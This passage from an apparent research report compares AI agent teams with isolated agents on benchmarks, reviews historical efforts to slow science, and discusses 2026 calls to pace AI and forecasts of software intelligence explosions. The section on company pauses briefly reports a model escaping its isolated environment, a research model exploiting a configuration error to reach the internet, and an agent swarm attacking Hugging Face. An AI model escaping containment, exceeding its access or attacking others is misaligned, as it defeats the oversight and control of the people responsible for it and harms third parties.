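Over 25 games, teams of five agents completed a game in 8.0% of attempts, compared with 2.2% for the best of five isolated agents. Teams of three did so in 4.6% of attempts, compared with 1.4% for the best of three isolated agents. It would have taken 33 isolated agents to match a team of five, and 13 to match a team of three.

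These ratios overstate the saving, because team members also have to read and write messages. A team of five used nearly twice as many tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) as five isolated agents. Park and colleagues report that the 33 isolated agents needed to match the team's result used 4.9 times as many tokens as the team, although their other figures imply about 3.5 times.

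The gain came from only four games:

| Game | Best of five isolated agents | Team of five |
|---|---|---|
| LP85 | 0% | 65% |
| FT09 | 40% | 100% |
| AR25 | 8% | 20% |
| SB26 | 8% | 15% |
| The other 21 games | 0% | 0% |

Two games, LP85 and FT09, account for 87% of the difference in success rate between teams and isolated agents. Without them, the teams' success rate would be 1.5% and the isolated agents' 0.7%. The result for LP85 is unlikely to be luck, because isolated agents never completed it in 64 attempts, while teams completed it in 13 out of 20. But a different selection of games could have produced a much larger or smaller average. Teams got further than isolated agents on 18 of the 25 games, including several that no agent finished.

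Isolated agents were ahead of agents that shared their results until each agent had produced about 400,000 tokens. In a separate test on LP85 and SB26, Park and colleagues divided one agent's normal allowance of moves among a team of five, and the team did worse than a single agent with the whole allowance. When each team member had a full allowance, the team beat a single agent with five times that allowance.

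A better model can matter more than better communication between agents. Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra succeed easily on this benchmark, whereas Sonnet 4.6 did not do so even when working with four other agents.

### Passing on partial results

Park and colleagues explain the advantage of sharing with a simple model of a task that takes several steps. Suppose one agent needs an hour for the first step and five for the second, while another needs five hours and then one. Working alone, each takes six hours. If they share what they find, both can start the second step after one hour, and the second agent completes it an hour later, so the task takes two hours.

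In general, if agent *i* needs time *X<sub>ij</sub>* for step *j*, the two finishing times are:

$$T_{\text{isolated}} = \min_i \sum_j X_{ij} \qquad\qquad T_{\text{team}} = \sum_j \min_i X_{ij}$$

Agents that share results can finish a task sooner because the whole team can move to the next step as soon as one member completes the current one. Suppose a task has ten steps, each takes one agent an hour on average, and discoveries arrive at random at a constant rate. On average, a lone agent needs ten hours, the fastest of five isolated agents needs about 6.6, and a team of five that shares results needs two. Doubling the team would halve its time, so the parallelisation exponent (λ) in this model is 1.

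The advantage disappears if the team's members all try the same thing. If five agents duplicate so much work that they search only as fast as two, the team needs five hours. If they search only as fast as one, it needs ten, and isolation would have been faster. Sharing also makes no difference to a task with only one step, because there is nothing to share until an agent has solved it.

Agents passed on results in this way in two longer tasks. In one, they had three hours to write a program that packs irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle. A score of 1 would mean no wasted space. The best of 20 teams of three scored 0.945, and the best of 60 isolated agents scored 0.883. In the winning team, one agent suggested placing each tile where it touched the most others, but its program was slow. A second agent wrote a fast version using only the first agent's message, and a third extended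 it to count contact with the walls. Some luck was involved, since other teams considered the same kind of search but could not make it run fast enough.

The other task was to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. After 96 hours, a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had written one of 1,957 bytes. The best program from four isolated agents was 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution is 2,461. At one point, an agent's design had fallen slightly behind the team's best. The agent combined it with another team member's design, and the combination beat both.

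### When agents cannot check their progress

In all these tasks, agents could check whether a partial result was an improvement. Park and colleagues also tested agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 practical computing tasks in which the official grader runs only after the agents have finished. A team of two solved 60.7%, two isolated agents 62.4% and a single agent 52.5%, so the team did not have the large advantage over isolated agents seen in the games. The comparison favours the isolated agents, because they get credit if either of their two answers is correct, while the team submits only one. The gap between the team and the isolated agents is also only one or two tasks, so it is not evidence that communication did harm.

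Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight of Teamwork*, found a case where communication did harm. They asked groups of five agents to find the formula behind a few rows of data. Each group produced 50 answers per problem. In some groups, the agents worked alone. Others formed a ring, in which each agent read one neighbour's latest answer, a star, in which everyone exchanged answers with a central agent, or a complete network, in which every agent was connected to every other. Shi and colleagues then took the formula from each group that best fitted the training data and tested it on new data.

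Across 100 problems, the geometric mean error was about twice as large for agents connected in a ring as for isolated agents. Most of the increase came from large failures on some problems, since the median error rose by only 2%. Agents in the star and complete networks did not do clearly better or worse than isolated agents.

The ring produced a median of two different formulas per problem, compared with seven for the complete network and 8.5 for the isolated agents. This seems to contradict Zollman's network theory, in which a ring preserves variety and a complete network destroys it, but the order of messages may explain the result. Agents in the ring answered one after another, each reading the answer its neighbour had just written, so one formula could reach every agent in a single round. Agents in the complete network answered at the same time and saw only the previous round's answers.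 The experiment therefore tested the effect of answering in sequence as much as the effect of a sparse network.

The agents also received no scores during the discussion, so they could not tell which of one another's formulas fitted well. That may have led agents in the complete network to drop good formulas. The complete network did as well as the isolated agents when Shi and colleagues chose the best formula from all 50 answers, but clearly worse when they chose only from the last round.

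The largest gain came from more isolation. Ten isolated agents giving five answers each had about a fifth of the error of one agent giving 50 (again a geometric mean), although the median improvement was only 22%. Long runs by one agent mostly repeated the same formula, so starting afresh helped more than having a long memory.

The main experiment used a small model from 2024 that was poor at the task. Even ten isolated agents did better than always guessing the average on only 38 of the 100 problems. The ring also did worse than isolation with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, on a subset of 41 problems, so the result does not depend entirely on the weak model.

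### How much work do isolated agents duplicate?

Copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) asked agents to improve a program for training a small language model, a task similar to the NanoGPT speedrun. Each experiment trained the model for five minutes on one chip. When six agents worked in isolation, five of them found the same first improvement within two experiments. They halved the amount of text that the model processes before each update. Gao and colleagues estimate that the group used about a third of its computing time on duplicate experiments. The agents then went in different directions, and nobody combined what they found.

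The score is in bits per byte, which measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Who did the research | Experiments | Best score (starting from 0.998) |
|---|---|---|
| Six isolated agents | 50 in total | 0.9833 |
| One agent | 50 | 0.9790 |
| One agent | 83 | 0.9773 |
| Team of nine that shared everything | 71 | 0.9777 |

The team ran more experiments than the isolated agents, but this does not explain the gap, because the team had reached its final score by about its 45th experiment. The gap is also several times larger than the usual variation between training runs. But Gao and colleagues ran the isolated group only once, and matched the groups by number of experiments rather than tokens. The team also had more help with planning, because three of its nine members only analysed results and proposed experiments.

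One agent that worked alone for 50 experiments did better than six isolated agents that split the same number among them. The single agent could build on everything it had found, while each of the six had only about eight experiments. Shi and colleagues found the opposite with formulas, probably because improvements to a training program add up, while later guesses at a formula mostly repeat earlier ones.

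After about 50 experiments, the team's lead over the lone agent was too small to distinguish from chance. The team's main advantage in this test was that it could use several chips at once without losing track of what it had learned. With four chips instead of one, the team finished experiments 2.2 times as fast. The speed-up was less than fourfold because the agents still needed time to think between experiments.

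The team was clearly better at a later stage. Starting from a program that the team had already improved, a lone agent found no improvements in 100 experiments, while the team recorded seven in 93. One of the seven only remeasured the starting point, but the others changed several parts of the program and included one change that the lone agent never proposed.

Sharing alone did not improve the score in one version of the experiment, where agents exchanged all their results but had to stay in teams that the researchers had fixed in advance. They scored 0.9833, the same as the isolated agents. On another task, predicting whether drugs damage the heart, isolated agents scored 0.853 and the team scored 0.867. But when Gao and colleagues ran the team twice more, its average was 0.853, the same as the isolated agents' score.

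### How much do additional agents add?

In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) increased the number of communicating agents to 1,024. The agents, all copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, had six hours to rebuild an existing program by running it and observing its behaviour, without seeing its code. They claimed parts of the work themselves, recorded facts and failed attempts on a shared board, and merged their code into one project.

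The largest test used pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats:

| Agents | Tests passed | Growth in tests passed per doubling | Fall in failed tests per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.9% | | |
| 128 | 50.9% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| 1,024 | 55.1% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Going from 1 agent to 128 takes seven doublings, and from 128 to 1,024 takes three. The growth in tests passed fell by more than half between these two ranges. But if we count failed tests in the same data, the benefit of each doubling fell by only about a third.

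Neither column measures the rate of progress, so 6% and 2.6% don't show how much faster research goes when the number of researchers doubles. No group can pass more than 100% of the tests, and the remaining tests may be much harder than the ones it has already passed. A group that passes 90% could raise its score by at most 11%, however quickly it worked.

The time taken to reach a fixed score is a better guide. Zhan and colleagues report that 128 agents had passed 30% of the pandoc tests by the half-hour check, 32 agents by the one-hour check and 8 agents by the 90-minute check. Taken at face value, 16 times as many agents reached that score three times as fast, which would mean a λ of about 0.4. This estimate is very rough because the checks were half an hour apart. The agents also started one at a time, every 30 seconds, so only about 60 of the 128 were running at the first check.

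The experiment had no comparison group of agents working in isolation, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from communication. Rebuilding pandoc is also easier to divide than most research, because one agent can work on tables while another works on footnotes.

In another study, communication mainly saved time. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in organisations with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. A single agent using the same number of tokens achieved about four fifths of the organisation's gain, and the best of eight isolated attempts scored about the same as the organisation. But Zarov and colleagues estimate that the organisation took about a third as long as the single agent and just over half as long as the isolated agents.

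The agents needed training to work together. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same kind of organisation without this training, each did worse on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Even the trained organisations did no better than single agents on coding benchmarks.

Adding agents can also make results worse. Gao and colleagues tried teams of 2, 4, 9 and 14 agents on three tasks, and the team of 14 was never the best. On the language-model task, the three smaller teams performed almost equally well, and the largest did much worse. On a protein task, the score fell with every increase in team size. These were mostly single runs. In this setup, extra agents produced more proposals and discussion but not many more experiments.

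### Agents can get stuck together

Agents that share their results can still run out of ideas. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied single agents, isolated groups and communicating teams on four tasks, including a programming contest and the training of a small language model. All three slowed down long before their money ran out. As the history of their attempts grew, the agents reasoned less and made smaller changes. In one contest, a team's typical edit shrank from about 150 lines of code to 30.

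Tan and colleagues therefore wiped the team's memory three times during each run, keeping only the best solution so far. Teams with these restarts beat four isolated agents by 10% on average at the same cost. But the isolated agents had no restarts, so the 10% combines the effects of communication and restarts. Before the first restart, the teams differed from the isolated agents only in being able to communicate, and they were 13% ahead on one task and slightly behind on another.

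To isolate the effect of forgetting, Tan and colleagues ran a separate test on groups that were already stuck on the programming contest. They either let the groups continue or restarted them from their best solution. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Group | Gain from continuing | Gain from restarting |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Four isolated agents | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Communicating team of four | 1.4% | 9.2% |

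Restarting also cost about half to two thirds as much, because the agents no longer had to reread a long history. The team gained the most on average, but its results varied so much between runs that its lead over the isolated agents may be due to chance.

These results seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, who kept a record of failures so that agents would not repeat them. But their agents also began each cycle in a new session and read only the written record. A short list of failed ideas may be useful even if the long conversation that produced it makes an agent too cautious.

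### How far these tasks resemble frontier AI research

In these experiments, sharing helped most when agents could check partial results, had enough budget to explore and kept trying different approaches. The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Park and colleagues varied the budget directly, but the evidence on checking partial results comes mainly from comparing tasks that also differed in other ways. The case for trying different approaches is partly theoretical, and Shi and colleagues found no consistent link between the number of different formulas and the quality of the result.

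Some work at frontier laboratories meets all three conditions. An engineer who makes a training program faster can measure the improvement within minutes, and a colleague can build on it the same day. But agents would have few reliable results to share about methods that are only useful in very large training runs. If they relied on small experiments instead, a misleading score could lead all of them to pursue the wrong methods. Agents also can't use scores to decide which research questions are worth asking.

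Budgets may be a greater obstacle at a frontier laboratory than in these experiments. A company can start thousands of copies of an agent, but they all have to share the company's chips. If every new agent leaves the others with fewer experiments, the company may end up like the team that had to divide one player's moves among five.

The agents in each experiment were also copies of the same model, and none had a career or a company to protect, so the experiments are a better guide to sharing within one laboratory than between competitors. Human researchers have more varied training and interests, so they may duplicate less work in isolation, but they also have reasons to hide their results. Sharing between rival companies might supply ideas that copies of one model would never produce, because the companies have different models and unpublished methods, but none of these experiments tested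 this.

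## Can researchers agree to slow a field down?

Researchers sometimes try to slow their whole field because they are afraid of what people might do with a discovery. Physicists tried to hold back nuclear research before the Second World War, biologists have paused risky experiments since, and in 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies said they wanted to slow down too. Companies that keep results secret may slow their rivals, but they rarely mean to slow the whole field.

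### Physicists and nuclear fission

In January 1939, physicists in the United States heard that chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, realised that if each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms in a chain reaction, and Germany might build a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes Szilard's efforts to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, to which Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first replied "Nuts!"

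By mid-March, physicists at Columbia and a team led by Frédéric Joliot in Paris had each found that fission releases neutrons. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay the Columbia papers, and Szilard's friends asked Joliot to do the same. Under their plan, laboratories would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would wait to print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Leading British physicists and a rival team in Washington promised their support.

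Joliot's team refused within about a week. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. A mistaken news release had also led them to think that the Washington team had already announced the same finding. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the refusal to something similar, a letter that one American sent to a journal before everyone had joined. In April the French published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. The attempt at secrecy had delayed the Columbia papers by a few weeks at most.

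A second attempt succeeded the next year. Around the start of June 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. On 15 June a journal printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists describing a step towards plutonium. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested its publication, which helped settle the argument in favour of secrecy. Within weeks, Breit's committee controlled what American physicists published on fission, without government help. Breit promised to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, so that physicists would still get credit for their work.

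Breit had a much easier task than Szilard, because he needed a few editors in one country to cooperate, while Szilard had needed every rival laboratory in several countries. France was also collapsing by then, and physicists who had opposed secrecy six months earlier had changed their minds.

The secrecy may have slowed Germany down. Physicists at Columbia had withheld a measurement from early 1940 showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that it absorbs too many and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But British scientists also thought carbon unpromising, so the secrecy may have slowed an ally too.

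Withholding the papers did not slow American research, because the people working on fission could still read them, and their work led to the Manhattan Project. The secrecy also prompted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov to urge Stalin to start a bomb project in 1942, after he noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission and guessed the reason.

### Recombinant DNA and dangerous viruses

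Biologists later agreed to pause some experiments. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter about *recombinant DNA*, which is DNA joined from different sources. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of this work could go ahead with safety precautions that matched the risk. The moratorium had lasted seven months, although the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did not issue detailed rules until June 1976.

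Berg later said that everyone had observed the moratorium. Nobody inspected laboratories, but an academic who broke the rules would have gained little without publishing, and publishing would have exposed the breach. The priority rule, which usually makes scientists hurry, therefore made cheating less attractive.

The moratorium did not slow the field for long. In 1978 Genentech and its academic partners produced human insulin in bacteria. They used synthetic DNA, which the NIH rules treated more leniently. A rival team from Harvard, which was working with human DNA, had to take its work to a high-security laboratory in Britain. The rules that followed the moratorium may have affected which methods scientists used more than how soon they succeeded.

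In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for *gain-of-function* experiments that it expected to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The NIH's director, Francis Collins, later said that the pause had at first halted 21 projects, of which ten received exemptions. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a new system for reviewing such projects. The government could enforce the pause because it was paying for the research, including some in other countries, but it had no control over research that others funded.

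| | Fission, 1939 | Fission, 1940 | Recombinant DNA | Gain of function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | Rival laboratories in several countries | American journal editors and authors | Biologists worldwide | One funder |
| What stopped | Publication | Publication | Two kinds of experiment | New US government funding |
| How anyone could check | Published papers were visible | Papers went through a committee | Cheats could not safely publish | The government controlled the grants |
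| Duration | A few weeks | About five years | Seven months | Three years and two months |
| Likely effect on pace | Almost none | May have delayed German reactors | A delay of months for some experiments | A delay of up to several years for some projects |

Nobody seems to have measured the effect on pace in any of these cases, so the last row is only a judgement. A pause in one kind of experiment can also free people to work on something else, as Celera's restrictions on genes may have done.

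### The calls to slow AI

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warned that once AI systems do most AI research, their abilities might grow faster than people can understand or control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording.

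On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei said that "pacing" did not mean halting, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

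The four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 29 September, leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that there were no new laws or real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

The companies renewed their appeals on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for a law that would make companies wait before using a new model to develop its successor, and suggested starting with 60 to 90 days. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. In December the companies that had signed the accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal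 controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These measures are meant to make AI safer and do not limit its pace.

### What the companies paused

OpenAI paused twice. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first pause in August, after an unreleased model escaped from its isolated environment. According to Heath, the company paused training of its most advanced models and shifted resources towards safety.

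The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and stopped using its most advanced models internally. It had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

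Anthropic's delay is longer but narrower. The company postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller research projects continued. It wanted time to protect the model from theft and make its behaviour more reliable. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety work is not good enough by January. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to develop more powerful ones.

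Outsiders have no way to check most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic also released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But it had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for investors, where a false statement could have legal consequences. The article accepts that Anthropic postponed something, but doubts that it gave up much.

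In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in his group's model, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic can keep improving its methods and existing models while it waits.

The waiting period has a larger effect because it interrupts the loop in which each model helps build the next. If the leading company always waited 14 days, AI able to fully automate AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and nobody can yet test them against experience.

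### Why one company's pause is not a pause of the field

Suppose the leading company stops all its research for six months, while a rival four months behind continues at its usual speed. The frontier stands still for only four months, until the rival catches up and starts to push it forward. When the leader resumes its research, it is two months behind.

In this example, a pause by the leading company delays the frontier by the length of the pause or the length of the company's lead, whichever is shorter. If a company with a two-month lead pauses for six weeks, it delays the frontier by six weeks and its lead shrinks to under three weeks. A pause by a company that isn't in the lead doesn't delay the frontier.

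The rival may also learn from the leader's products and papers, in which case it will advance more slowly once the leader stops releasing new ones. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose every American company stopped for a year and the best Chinese company was nine months behind. At its usual speed, the Chinese company would take the lead after nine months. At half that speed, it would still be three months behind at the end of the year, and the frontier would not have advanced.

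The delay could be shorter than calculated above if the companies used the pause to collect chips and plan experiments, because they would then move faster than usual when they restarted.

### Could everyone agree?

A company that fears AI may still see continuing as safer than stopping alone. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), gave an example with invented odds. If Anthropic thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well when it leads, and a 60% chance when somebody else does, it has a reason not to stop alone. If every company trusts itself more than its rivals, none will stop first, even though all might prefer to stop together.

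Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, thinks people exaggerate how hard it is to coordinate a slowdown in AI. She notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all say AI is very dangerous, and that they are rich, capable and well connected. If these four decided to pause together, she thinks they would probably manage to win over the other people they needed and work out how to check compliance. She suspects they haven't tried very hard, and asks what would stop them from talking to China's leader.

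The four companies' quick agreement in September supports her on the first step, and Asilomar is a good precedent for scientists restraining themselves without a law. But biologists had to publish to benefit from a forbidden experiment, whereas a company can profit from a model trained in secret. An agreement between AI companies therefore needs inspectors, which Asilomar did not need. It may also need the government's permission, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists President Trump's opposition, competition and the desire for profit among the obstacles.

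Critics also fear that a slowdown would strengthen the largest companies just as many others are trying to catch up, according to *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because small companies, unlike large ones, cannot absorb the fixed costs of audits.

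This depends on which rules a government chooses. If only the leaders pause, smaller companies can catch up, as the rival does in the example. If everyone has to pause, the leaders keep their lead, and if everyone has to pay for the same audits, small companies suffer most. A law could exempt companies that train only small models, but Axios notes that safety advocates worry about small models too, especially open-weight ones, which users can alter.

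The objection about foreign rivals is harder to answer, because no American law can bind a Chinese company. Fortune (2026) describes a long-held belief that a pause would give China an advantage, and mentions a possible solution modelled on nuclear arms control, in which each side accepts limits and can verify the other's compliance. Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither possible nor desirable. He would restrict China's access to advanced chips while seeking its cooperation on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American lead is long enough to allow reasonable precautions.

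Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead would last. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. Szilard had a similar idea in 1939, when he argued that if Columbia kept its results secret, Joliot would have to join in to see them. Nobody found out whether he was right, because Columbia gave up on secrecy after Joliot refused.

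Lifland's plan could work only if each country could tell whether the other had stopped. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline would not reveal a secret training run.

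## How should this evidence change forecasts of AI progress?

Many forecasters predict AI progress by assuming that a measure such as METR's time horizon will keep growing at the same rate. Their calculations leave out how companies organise research, but the trend already reflects it, because the companies behind the data were keeping secrets, repeating one another's work and learning from one another's products. Anyone who extends the trend and then lowers the forecast to account for secrecy is therefore counting secrecy twice.

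A forecaster has reason to depart from the trend only if the organisation of research will change, for example if the leading companies merge, stop publishing altogether or hand most of their research to AI agents. Estimating the effect requires a model that can account for organisation, such as the idea production function. The estimate depends heavily on whether people or AI systems do the research.

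### The cost of a lasting fall in research productivity

Suppose that people do the research, and that their companies become so secretive that research productivity (θ) falls by 30% and never recovers. Research effort starts at *R*₀ and grows at a steady rate *n*. Solving the idea production function for the level of technology then gives, once the starting level no longer matters much:

$$A^{\beta} = \frac{\beta\,\theta R_0^{\lambda}}{\lambda n}\; e^{\lambda n t}$$

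On the right-hand side, θ multiplies a term that grows with time. A field with 30% lower θ reaches any given level of technology once that term has grown by an extra factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. The wait is:

$$\text{delay} = \frac{\ln(1/0.7)}{\lambda n}$$

If effort doubles every year, *n* is about 0.69. With a parallelisation exponent (λ) of 0.5, the delay is 0.36 divided by 0.35, or about one year. The delay does not depend on the difficulty exponent (β), because two effects cancel out. When improvements quickly get harder to find, a fall in θ reduces the field's technology by less, but the field takes longer to make up each bit of lost ground.

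In this example, the delay grows from about three months after one year to ten months after five. By then the field is progressing at 93% of its former rate, and it continues to approach that rate.

The table shows the eventual delay when λ is 0.5.

| Lasting fall in θ | Effort grows 4% a year | Effort doubles every year | Effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 4 months | 2 months |
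| 30% | 18 years | 12 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 35 years | 2 years | 15 months |

AI research has recently been on the right-hand side of this table. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Growth this fast soon makes up for poor organisation. If growth slowed to 25% a year, the same 30% fall in θ would eventually delay progress by more than three years.

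These delays apply only to methods. If methods account for a quarter to 40% of AI's growth, as estimated earlier, a one-year delay in methods delays AI as a whole by three to five months.

A lasting fall in λ would do more damage, because it lowers the long-run growth rate. If β is 0.5 and effort doubles every year, methods improve 2.6-fold a year when λ is 0.7 but only 1.7-fold when λ is 0.4, so the field would fall further behind its previous path every year.

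### When AI systems do the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Better methods let the same chips run more AI researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* in the idea production function, and dividing by *A*, gives the growth rate of technology:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as technology improves, even without new chips. If λ is smaller, each improvement still adds researchers, but too few to offset the rising difficulty. Forecasters usually express this as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, and the growth rate rises when *r* is above 1.

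Suppose that β is 0.5 and that methods take three months to become twice as good for the first time after AI takes over. If λ is 0.7, *r* is 1.4, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and methods become 1,000 times better in about 17 months. If λ is 0.4, *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 7% longer than the one before, and the same improvement takes about 42 months. With λ at 0.7, the formula gives infinitely good methods after 23 months, which is impossible, so it must fail before then.

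A change in λ could turn acceleration into a slowdown, whereas a 30% fall in θ would only lengthen the 17 months to 25 and the 42 months to 60. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes a similar point about human history. Writing, printing and digital networks let more people work in parallel and reuse earlier results, and progress can accelerate if this outweighs the growing effort that each improvement needs.

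### Where forecasters get their numbers

Researchers usually estimate *r* by counting how many times a technology doubles in quality each time the total research on it doubles. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected such estimates from Epoch AI. They consider the estimate for computer vision between 2012 and 2022 the most relevant. Each time total research in that field doubled, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

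Even if *r* is below 1, progress could be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson give an example in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. They think this may be comparable to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems when they wrote, which also came from more and better chips.

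Davidson and Thomas Houlden built a fuller model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In this model, researchers also need computing power for experiments, and its supply is fixed. They assume that thinking and experiments each contribute half of research input, so *r* becomes 0.5 × λ/β. Their middle values are 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, which makes *r* 1.2. They treat any *r* from 0.4 to 3.6 as possible.

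They reached 1.2 by adjusting the computer vision estimate:

| Adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training, for example through better prompting | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer gain access to larger training runs, where new methods may be easy to find | 1.7 |
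| Researchers will have used up some of the easy improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

Most of these adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, and several are guesses. Davidson and Houlden therefore put the chance that progress would accelerate at only about 60%. They also estimate about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. Part of that progress would come from an initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, which they estimate at 2- to 32-fold, with a middle value of 8.

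One of their estimates of that jump shows the effect of λ. They imagine replacing every human researcher with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. The faster thinking speeds up progress by a factor of 5.5, limited only by the shortage of experiments. The extra researchers add a factor of just 2.8, because they face the same shortage and also get in one another's way. Together they make research 15 times as fast. That total would be about 11 if the AI systems coordinated worse and λ were 0.4, or 30 if they coordinated perfectly and λ were 1.

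Another approach puts less weight on numbers and more on judgement. The AI Futures Model, from Lifland's group, includes *research taste*, which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Davidson and Houlden report figures from *AI 2027*, an earlier forecast that Lifland worked on. In that forecast, AI that matches the best human programmers speeds up progress 5-fold, and AI that matches the best human researchers speeds it up 417-fold. If that forecast is right, coordination would matter less, because most of the gain would come from better choices.

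### Why human data may mislead

When technology and research effort both grow steadily, technology grows at λ*n*/β, where *n* is the growth rate of research effort. An economist can therefore find λ/β by dividing the first growth rate by the second, without knowing either exponent. But the economist cannot tell from that ratio whether researchers coordinate well (a high λ) and improvements quickly get harder (a high β), or researchers coordinate badly and improvements get harder slowly. For example, the ratio is 1.4 when λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, and also when λ is 0.28 and β is 0.2.

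The ratio may be enough to forecast progress by human researchers, but not by AI researchers, because β is mostly a property of the problem, while λ also depends on who is working on it and how they share results. Suppose that 1.4 was the right value for computer vision because human researchers had a λ of 0.7 and β was 0.5. If AI agents face the same β but have a λ of 0.4, their *r* is 0.8, and progress would slow down when a forecast based on the human data would have been for acceleration.

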